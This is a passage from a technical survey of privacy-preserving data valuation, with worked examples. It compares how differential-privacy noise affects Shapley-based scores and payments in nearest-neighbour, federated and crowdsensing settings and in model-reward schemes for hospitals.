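A real attacker has to guess what the other records look like. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' test, the attacker drew 32 random datasets from similar data, scored the copy in each one with and without the original, and checked which set of scores the real score resembled more. They ran the attack on nine datasets, with 200 records in the database and eight choices of how many neighbours vote. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that the attack rates a record in the database as more likely to be there than one that isn't,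 which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack reached 0.765 at best and stayed below 0.6 in about two thirds of the 72 cases. The leak is real but usually small, although they did not look for the strongest attack.

### Whose record the noise protects

Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of the Shapley value, because the noise must be large enough to mask the biggest change that one record could make to the output. This change is called the sensitivity.

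Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that how bad this conflict is depends on who sees the scores. If participant i learns only its own score, the noise has to protect every record except i's own, which i already knows, so the score may depend on i's data without limit. If the organiser publishes all the scores, the noise in i's score also has to hide i's data from everybody else.

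The noise map gives an example in which reputations lie between 1 and 3 and everyone knows how many users there are. If user 3's reputation changes from 1 to 3, user 1's payment changes by only 0.068, but user 3's own payment changes by 1.674. The platform therefore needs noise that covers a change of 0.068 to give each user a private payment.

The usual choice is Laplace noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and has an average size equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The table shows the effect of the platform adding it separately to each of the three payments, 0.667, 1.538 and 2.410.

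| ε | Average size of the noise | Chance that user 1 gets more than user 2 | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.001% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.35% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 23% | 1.67 |

The order of two payments reverses when the smaller payment's noise exceeds the larger's by more than the gap between the payments, which is 0.871 for users 1 and 2. At ε = 0.1, the platform might draw noise of +0.9, −0.4 and +0.3, making the payments 1.567, 1.138 and 2.710. User 1 then earns more than user 2 despite having half the reputation. The total also rises from 4.615 to 5.415, because independent draws almost never sum to zero.

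Scaling the payments back to a total of 4.615 would break the privacy guarantee. User 1's payment would depend on user 3's noisy payment, whose noise is enough to hide a change of 0.068 but not one of 1.674. User 3's protection could weaken from ε = 0.1 to about ε = 2.7. Instead, the platform has to keep any surplus or cover any shortfall.

Publishing all three payments has the same effect on privacy as revealing user 3's payment. To publish them safely, the platform would need noise with an average size of 1.81 at ε = 1, which is more than user 1 or user 2 earns. Users who compare their payments in private also weaken the guarantee, because the ε values add up when each payment has its own noise.

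The noise map is an easy case because, under its formula, each payment depends only slightly on any one other user. To see how much scores change with a trained model, Fu and colleagues estimated the Shapley value of every image in a small set of handwritten digits, flipped one label and estimated the values again. With the standard method of random orders, the largest change in any score was 4.6 times the average size of a score. The largest change was about equal to the average with a method that used coalitions of one fixed size, and over 100 times the average with the crudest method. Noise large enough to hide such changes would obscure most of the scores.

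Some of this change probably comes from the random sampling, which differs between the two runs, and the flipped image's own score may be among those counted. But the noise has to cover the worst case, and a single flipped label is unlikely to be the worst case.

### Sampling small coalitions

Watson and colleagues try to reduce the sensitivity by relying on the diminishing returns from extra data. They assume that adding one record to a coalition of k records changes its worth by at most c/k, for some constant c. This holds for the error rate on the training data, since one more record among 100 can change the lowest achievable error rate by at most one percentage point.

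For the loss on new examples, they rely on uniform stability, which limits how much a model's loss on any example can change when one training record is removed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has this property, with c = L²κ²/(2λ), where L is the steepest slope of the loss, κ limits the size of a record, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Under this assumption, large coalitions hardly matter, because a record's contribution to them is bound to be close to zero. The method therefore spends most of its effort on small ones. To value record i among n records, it takes four steps:

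1. Sort the coalitions without i into layers, so that layer k holds those with k records.
2. Draw about mₖ = c²/(2α²k²) × ln(2n/β) coalitions from layer k, where α is the error allowed and β is the chance of exceeding it.
3. Average i's marginal contributions within each layer, then average the results over the layers.
4. Add Laplace noise to the final average.

The third step gives every coalition size the same weight, as the Shapley formula does. The method draws a hundredth as many ten-member coalitions as one-member coalitions.

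Watson and colleagues prove three things. Before the noise, the estimate is within α of the true value with probability at least 1 − β, and the number of coalitions grows only with the logarithm of n. The chance that the calculation uses any particular other record is at most

p = (c² ln n)/(2α²n) × ln(2n/β)

Finally, the score satisfies differential privacy if the average size of the noise is

[ L²κ²/(nλ) ] × [ 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) ] / ln( (e^ε − 1)/p + 1 )

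This version comes from the paper's appendix, which corrects a larger figure in the main text. The part before the division sign is the sensitivity, which shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. The logarithm grows as the calculation uses fewer records, which reduces the noise. A record that the calculation doesn't use can't influence the score, so a high chance of being left out protects it. If the calculation uses every record, p is 1 and the logarithm equals ε, as in the noise-map example. With a million records, c = 1 and α = β = 0.05, p is at most 5%, and the noise at ε = 1 is 3.6 times smaller than at p = 1.

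One could instead train every coalition's model privately and add no noise to the score. Watson and colleagues reject this because it would mask the marginal contributions and use up the privacy budget, since each sampled coalition requires training two models. A thousand coalitions would mean 2,000 models sharing a total ε of 1, or 0.0005 each if the privacy losses simply add up, whereas noise on the score has to cover only one number.

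### Does the ranking survive?

Watson and colleagues tested the method on 100 records at a time with logistic regression. At ε = 1, the rank correlation between the noisy and noise-free scores was 0.61 for census records and 0.89 for diabetes data. They report no other privacy level, so the results don't show how quickly the ranking worsens as ε falls. Removing the records with the highest noisy scores lowered accuracy faster than removing records at random.

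These correlations are surprisingly high. If a marginal contribution is at most c/k, no score can exceed half the sensitivity. Without the reward for using few records, the noise at ε = 1 would be twice as large on average as the largest possible score and would obscure most of the ranking. With only 100 records, the bound on p exceeds 1 unless c is below about 0.11, and making the reward large enough would require a c so small that the method would evaluate hardly any coalitions. The experiments therefore probably used less noise than the theorem requires, or the real contributions exceeded the assumed limit, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold.

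Others question the assumption itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody can verify uniform stability for neural networks, and that it may fail even for logistic regression when training involves random steps or stops early. Fu and colleagues add that the layered estimate is only about as good as the crudest kind of sampling. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover neural networks.

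The assumption is more useful when the participants are hospitals and the guarantee covers single patients. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 patients each. Every coalition that includes a given patient has at least 1,000 records, so removing that patient changes the coalition's worth by at most c/1,000. Another hospital's score is an average of differences between two coalitions' worth, so it changes by at most c/500. With c = 1 and ε = 1, the noise would average 0.002 or less, while the average score would be 0.08 if the hospitals together improve the utility by 0.8. But the hospitals would probably want a neural network for their X-rays, and the assumption may not hold for one.

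### Counting neighbours

Wang, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a classifier in which one record has little effect. In the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, adding one record can push another out of the vote. They prove that a score can change by 1/4 or more when there are two classes. A typical score among 1,000 records is around 0.001.

Threshold KNN-Shapley instead lets every record within a fixed distance of the test patient vote, and picks a label at random if no record is that close. Whether a record votes no longer depends on the other records. Each Shapley value then depends on the rest of the data only through three counts: the number of records, the number that vote, and the number that vote for the correct label. One record changes each count by at most 1, so the server adds noise to the counts and calculates the scores from the noisy counts.

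The published formula can be simplified, because records too far away to vote are null players and the total number of records cancels out. Let m be the number of voters including the record in question, C the number of classes, and a the share of the other voters with the correct label. If y is 1 when the record's own label is correct and 0 otherwise, its value is

φ = (1/m) × [ y − 1/C + (y − a) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) ]

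Two noisy counts would therefore be enough, which would allow about 18% less noise.

Suppose there are two classes and 50 voters, and 30 of the other 49 have the correct label. A correctly labelled record is worth 0.037 and a wrongly labelled one −0.053. If the noise changes the counts from 49 to 54 and from 30 to 25, the values become 0.044 and −0.039. The amounts have changed by 19% and 26%, but the wrong label is still obvious from its negative value.

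This explains why the method works well in the experiments, which test whether low scores identify wrong labels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and measured the chance that a wrongly labelled record scores below a correctly labelled one. The table compares their method with ordinary nearest-neighbour values, with enough noise added to give the same privacy guarantee. "Sampled" means that each calculation uses a random 1% of the records, which reduces the noise needed.

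| Dataset | Threshold, no noise | Threshold, ε = 1 | Threshold, ε = 0.5 | Threshold, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary and sampled, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.490 | 0.733 |
| Phoneme | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| CPU | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.490 | 0.881 |

The threshold method also uses sampling. Noise protected the records from the copying attack, too. Without noise, the attack on threshold scores reached an AUROC of 0.80. With noise at ε = 0.5 or 1, the AUROC stayed between 0.42 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

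The server draws the noise once and uses the same noisy counts for everybody. Participants who compare their scores therefore learn nothing beyond those counts, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as it did for the users on the noise map. But a hospital that adds up the scores of its 1,000 records to calculate its payment can't expect the errors to cancel, because they all come from the same counts. The errors can cancel only over many test patients.

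Finding wrong labels is also much easier than dividing money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave open how the noise affects the fairness of payments. They assume a trusted server that sees every record, and don't protect the test set.

### Noise on the updates

Clients who don't trust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them. Anything the server calculates from the noisy updates then has the same privacy guarantee as the updates, without further noise, so the server can publish all the scores. But the noise also ends up in the shared model.

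Jaramillo Velez and colleagues say that this approach "severely degrades utility", but they cite Watson and colleagues, who add noise to the final score and not to the updates. *Data Value Estimation on Private Gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It studies a method that puts the participants in random orders and, for each order, trains a model by having them update it in turn. A participant receives a different model in each order, so they have to release a new noisy update every time.

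When noise is added to each update, sampling more orders makes the scores less accurate. With k orders, each participant releases k updates, so the variance of the noise on each must grow in proportion to k to keep the same ε. Near a good model the loss is curved, so its error grows with the square of the noise, and the variance of that error grows with k². Averaging over k orders divides this variance by k, so the variance of the average still grows with k. In the experiments, using more orders brought the scores closer to a random ranking.

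They replace each noisy update with the average of all the noisy updates the participant has released so far. This cancels much of the noise without weakening privacy, because those updates are already public. They also discard the scores from the earliest orders, when there are few updates to average. If the participant's true updates vary randomly around a common average, the variance due to noise then stays below a constant, however large k is. The drawback is that an old update may not suit the current model.

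In one test, 30% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits were wrong. Banzhaf values identified them with an AUROC of 0.985 without noise, 0.532 with independent noise at ε = 1, and 0.827 with averaged noise. Zhou and colleagues also simulated federated learning with 50 clients. Independent noise lowered the AUROC by 0.195 for digits and 0.167 for photographs, while averaged noise lowered it by 0.081 and 0.042. The number of rounds matters in the same way as the number of orders did. Within a round, the server can test any number of coalitions with the same noisy updates.

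Finding the most valuable records is harder. Fu and colleagues used noisy updates to train a network on photographs. They scored each training image by how well its updates matched those that would help with a given test image, then compared the 100 highest-scoring images with the top 100 from a run without noise.

| ε | Images in both lists, basic score | Images in both lists, Shapley-based score |
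|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 47% | 41% |

Two random lists would have almost no images in common, so these scores still contain a lot of information. But about half of the top 100 changed even at ε = 68, which gives almost no protection, and adding more noise made little further difference. Part of the change may therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues don't report how closely two runs without noise agree. The same noisy training made wrong labels only slightly harder to detect.

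Noise on the training updates doesn't protect the test set either. Fu and colleagues point out that such a score compares a participant's update with one computed from the test data, so the participant can learn something about the test patients from it. If those patients' records come from another hospital, the organiser has to protect them separately, for example by computing the comparison under encryption and adding noise that also protects the test records.

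## Participants who choose how much privacy to keep

The schemes described so far apply the same noise level to everyone. But people differ in how much they mind a stranger knowing their movements, and hospitals differ in what their patients and lawyers will accept. Some schemes therefore let participants choose how much noise to add to their own data before sharing it. The organiser never sees the clean data and has to decide how much less to pay for the noisy data.

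### Noise in motion data

Abu Alsheikh, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy-Privacy Tradeoff of Mobile Crowdsensing*, consider a service that works out what people are doing from the motion sensors in their phones. Each user picks a noise level without knowing what the others chose, adds random noise of that variance to the readings, and sends them to a mediator. The mediator pays user n

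Fₙ = f(all data) − f(all data except n's)

where f is the accuracy of a model trained on those data. This is the leave-one-out score turned into money. A user whose data lower the accuracy gets a negative payment.

The experiment used 1,098,207 accelerometer samples, about 25 minutes per person, from 36 people walking, jogging, using stairs, sitting and standing. With no noise, the model was 92.5% accurate. A model trained only on User 3's data, the best of any user's, was 68.3% accurate. The amount of data was a poor guide to its quality. For example, User 1 sent more data than User 2, but the model trained on User 1's data was less accurate.

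Users 2 and 3 then added noise. The more User 3 added, the less accurate the shared model became and the less User 3 earned. When the noise variance was above 8, the model was better without User 3's data, so the service would do best to drop User 3.

It is hard to tell how much privacy a variance of 8 provides. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues equate the variance with t in t-closeness, an older privacy standard. It requires the distribution of sensitive values in any group of similar-looking records to be within a distance t of their distribution in the whole dataset. Privacy increases with variance but decreases with t, so the two can't be the same number.

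### Are clean data the best choice?

Abu Alsheikh and colleagues state that sending true data is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other choice gives a user a higher payoff, whatever the other users do. This is roughly right if users care only about the payment, because noise normally lowers accuracy. But users add noise because they lose something when their data is exposed, and the claim leaves out that loss.

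Suppose clean data earn a user $12 and each unit of variance reduces this by $1.50, so the payment reaches zero at 8. Exposure costs the user c dollars with clean data and c/(1 + p) with noise of variance p. The user's net gain is then

12 − 1.5p − c/(1 + p)

| Cost of exposure, c | Best choice | Net gain | Net gain with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No noise | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| $6 | Variance of 1 | $7.50 | $6.00 |
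| $20 | Variance of 2.65 | $2.55 | −$8.00 |
| $40 | Stay away | $0 | −$28.00 |

Clean data are the best choice only for users whose cost of exposure is $1.50 or less.

If the service pays what accuracy is worth to it, the payment rule has the advantage that users add noise only as long as the extra privacy is worth more to them than the lost accuracy is to the service. This is because user n can't influence f(all data except n's), so a user who maximises their payment minus their cost of exposure also maximises the value of the model minus that cost. Shapley payments would not generally do this. Users would tend to keep too little privacy, for the same reason that Shapley payments can make people work too much.

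### Sharing one identity

Users can also pool their data under one identity, so that the service can't tell which of them sent a reading. The mediator pays the pool based on how much accuracy the service would lose without the pool's data, and the members split the payment by Shapley value. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues report that Users 2 and 3 earned the same in a pool as they did separately, while gaining extra anonymity.

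This can't hold in general. Write F₂ and F₃ for the separate payments and F₂₃ for the pool's payment. The Shapley value gives User 2

½ × (F₂ + F₂₃ − F₃)

and User 3 gets the rest. Pooling therefore changes each user's pay by the same amount, ½ × (F₂₃ − F₂ − F₃). Their pay stays the same only if F₂₃ = F₂ + F₃, which means that User 2's data add as much with User 3's data present as without them.

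When data overlap, as they usually do, pooling raises pay. On the three-user noise map, leave-one-out payments give users 1 and 2 0.449 and 1.282. As a pool, they would get 4.615 − 2.727 = 1.888, split into 0.527 and 1.361. If user 3 joined too, the pool would get the full 4.615, and everyone would receive their ordinary Shapley value. Pooling lowers pay when participants reinforce one another, as in the toy example with participants worth 5, 10 and 15 alone and 100 together, where the first two would each lose 7.5 by pooling.

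In the experiment, Users 2 and 3 may have overlapped very little. The payments are also small differences between the accuracies of two trained networks. These accuracies vary between training runs, so a modest change in pay would be hard to see.

The split also weakens the anonymity. Computing F₂ and F₃ requires training one model without User 2's data and another without User 3's, so whoever trains them must know who sent which readings. The two users could keep that information private only if they had everyone else's data and did the training themselves.

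*A new differential privacy preserving crowdsensing scheme based on the Owen value* (Kim, 2019) groups devices that chose the same ε and calculates payments to the groups and their members together. Each device receives its Owen value, which is its average marginal contribution over only those orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

In Kim's example, three devices are worth 20, 30 and 40 alone. Devices 1 and 2 together are worth 90, devices 1 and 3 are worth 80, devices 2 and 3 are worth 70, and all three are worth 120. The Shapley value pays each of them 40. If devices 1 and 2 form a group, the calculation leaves out the two orders in which device 3 arrives between them, and the payments become 42.5, 42.5 and 35. The total is fixed at 120, so the pair's gain comes out of device 3's pay, and device 3 receives less only because it chose a different privacy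 level.

Kim also simulated 100 devices and reports more completed tasks, more participation and more equal pay for the same contribution than under three earlier schemes, including one by Abu Alsheikh and colleagues. However, the devices' ε values were 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95, and under Kim's formula, raising ε from 0.85 to 0.95 increases a device's contribution by less than 2%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the scheme would perform when some people want far more privacy than others.

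### Rewarding hospitals with models

In *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reward organisations with models instead of money, partly because payments can raise legal difficulties. An organisation that contributes more, such as a hospital, gets a better model.

The method suits models that need only certain totals from the data. To fit a straight line, for example, one needs only the sums of the squares and products of the inputs and outputs. Two hospitals' totals simply add up, so a mediator can build the model of any coalition without the records. The scheme works as follows:

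1. The hospitals agree on a type of model and a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the model's parameters before they see any data.
2. Each hospital chooses its own ε, adds noise to its totals, and sends them to the mediator along with its number of patients and the size of the noise. The noise has a variance of λΔ²/(2ε), where Δ is the most that one patient can change the totals. The constant λ belongs to Rényi differential privacy, the variant used here, and is the same for everyone.
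3. For each coalition, the mediator updates the prior with the coalition's totals, allowing for the noise.
4. The coalition's worth is how far the updated beliefs are from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Noisy totals usually change the beliefs less, so they are worth less.
5. The mediator calculates the Shapley values φᵢ. The hospital with the highest one, φ_max, gets the full model, and each of the others gets a model worth v(N) × (φᵢ/φ_max)^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.
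6. To weaken a model, the mediator scales down everybody's totals, as if there had been fewer patients, until the model has the right worth.

Nobody has to supply a test set. Each hospital also gives up privacy only once, however many coalitions the mediator evaluates.

Suppose that hospitals A and B have 100 patients each and want to estimate the average of some blood value. In units where the prior and the patients' values both have a variance of 1, n patients are worth ½ ln(1 + n) on average. A adds no noise, while B chooses ε = 0.04, which means a noise variance of 900 if λ is 2 and the values have a range of 6. B's noisy total is as informative as noise-free data from 10 patients.

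A alone is worth 2.308, B alone 1.199, and the two together 2.355. Their Shapley values are 1.732 and 0.623. A gets the full model, which rests on the equivalent of 110 patients. What B gets depends on ρ:

| ρ | Worth of B's model | As uncertain as a model from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.237 | 87 patients |
| 0.2 | 1.919 | 46 patients |
| 1 | 0.847 | 5 patients |

With ρ above 0.66, B would do better to train on its own noisy data, so the mediator has to choose a lower value.

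Sim and colleagues ran experiments with three parties on artificial data, Californian house prices and diabetes records. They varied one party's ε from 0.004 to 12.5 and kept the others at 0.2. As that party gave up more privacy, its Shapley value and the worth of its model rose. When it added little noise, it became the most valuable of the three, although another party had more data. The model it received from the collaboration also predicted better than one trained only on its own noisy data, especially when it had chosen strong privacy.

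But a hospital that doesn't need noise when it works alone may prefer to stay out. B's 100 clean records are worth 2.308 to B, more than the 1.919 it would get at ρ = 0.2. Sim and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a hospital may want noise even in a model it trains by itself, so that its doctors can't use the model to infer facts about particular patients.

The mediator also has no way to check how much noise a hospital added. In one test, the mediator treated the noisy totals as exact. On the housing and diabetes data, the party that varied its ε became less valuable as it reduced its noise. At strong privacy levels, it could even be the most valuable of the three, because large random numbers change the beliefs a lot. A hospital could probably exploit this by adding much more noise than it declares. Sim and colleagues reply that false totals would also spoil the model the hospital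 gets back. This should deter a hospital that wants a good model, but not one that wants to harm its rivals.

The scheme doesn't yet cover ordinary neural networks, because their training data can't be reduced to a few totals. Sim and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network to turn each image into a short list of features, then applying their method to the features.

### Paying more to people who value privacy

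In the schemes so far, a participant who wants more privacy earns less. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Dealer*, let such participants ask for more. A broker buys data, trains several versions of a model with different values of ε, and sells them. For a version with privacy level ε, owner i asks for

cᵢ(ε) = bᵢ × e^(sᵢ × ε)

where bᵢ is proportional to the owner's Shapley value and sᵢ, which the owner chooses, is their sensitivity to losing privacy. Suppose two owners have identical data and a base price of $10, with sensitivities of 0.5 and 2. For a version with ε = 0.1, they ask for $10.51 and $12.21. For one with ε = 1, they ask for $16.49 and $73.89.

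The broker has a limited budget for each version and tries to buy as much total Shapley value as possible. The second owner offers the same data at more than four times the price, so the broker will leave that owner out first. Liu, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that very privacy-minded owners may not be selected.

They also say that the payments keep the four Shapley axioms. But symmetry fails in this example because identical data earn different amounts. It can hold only if owners with equal data also have the same sensitivity.

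The Shapley values come from a model trained without noise. Liu, Lou and colleagues explain that calculating them again for every ε would take much more computation, and that an owner who gave up more privacy might then not earn more. Sim and colleagues object to paying the Shapley value of the raw data multiplied by a function of ε, because this ignores how noise reduces what a participant adds to the others' data.

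Using noise-free Shapley values also weakens the privacy guarantee. The broker uses these values to decide whose data to include, and one person's record can affect everyone's values. The noise added in training protects the selected records, but not the selection itself or the payments. The broker sees all the raw data anyway, and Liu, Lou and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy and that owners are honest about their sensitivity. An owner who doesn't care about privacy could claim a high sensitivity, and the only risk would be being left out.

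In an experiment with chess data, the broker's algorithms chose about 800 of 3,000 training records, and models trained on those records were more accurate than models trained on all 3,000. However, the algorithms ranked records by the absolute size of their Shapley values, so a harmful record ranked as high as a helpful one whose value was the same size.

Some newer federated learning schemes pay clients according to their privacy level instead of their Shapley value. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients earn tokens that depend on their ε, and the server sets the token rule so that all participants choose the same ε. Clients in effect decide only whether to take part, and they stay only as long as the better model is worth more to them than the privacy they lose.

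*JSAM* (2026) notes that Shapley-based schemes typically don't address the problems that formal privacy guarantees create, and that payments must reflect differences in how much clients value privacy. According to *CoSIFL* (2025), an incentive scheme should, among other aims, reward low-noise contributions and be fair to clients who need privacy. These two aims conflict whenever the clients who need privacy add the most noise.

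### Should privacy lower the pay?

The argument for paying participants less when they add more noise is that the noise makes the model worse for everyone else. If hospital B had added no noise, both hospitals could have had a model based on 200 patients instead of the equivalent of 110. If rewards didn't depend on noise, each participant could add as much as they liked, and the shared model might become useless. Sim and colleagues add that parties may choose strong privacy out of excessive caution, mistrust or convenience, and that a lower reward makes them consider how much privacy they need.

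The argument against letting participants choose is that most people don't control how much exposure would harm them. Motion data can reveal a limp, and a psychiatric hospital has more reason than an eye clinic to hide who its patients are. When pay depends on how useful the data is, these participants have to accept either less money or more exposure, while people with nothing to hide give up neither. In the earlier example, the user who would lose $20 from exposure ends up with $2.55, and the one who would lose $1 ends up with $11. Paying more for cleaner data also encourages people who need the money to give up privacy.

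In *Dealer*, the people who buy the models cover the payments to owners, but the broker pays only the owners it can afford. The rest get nothing, and the model may work less well for people like them.

Lower pay makes more sense if participants can respond to it. It may persuade an overcautious hospital to choose a larger ε. But if the law or patients' illnesses determine a hospital's ε, lower pay only moves money from that hospital to others.

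With a fixed budget, paying B more means paying A less, but when the reward is a model, the mediator can give B a better copy without making A's worse. In the example, B's noise unavoidably reduces the best possible model from the equivalent of 200 patients to 110. At ρ = 0.2, the mediator then weakens B's copy further, to the equivalent of 46 patients. This weakening helps A only if the hospitals compete or if it persuades B to add less noise next time. Meanwhile, B's patients get worse predictions, even though the hospital chose ε for them.

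Sim and colleagues suggest a smaller ρ, which makes the models more equal, and a minimum level of privacy. The minimum would stop anyone from selling all their privacy, but it would affect small participants the most, because the amount of noise depends on ε, not the number of patients. At ε = 0.04, a hospital with 1,000 patients would contribute as much information as 526 patients without noise, and one with 100 would contribute as much as 10. A clinic with 10 patients would contribute about a tenth as much as one patient without noise, and so would earn almost nothing.
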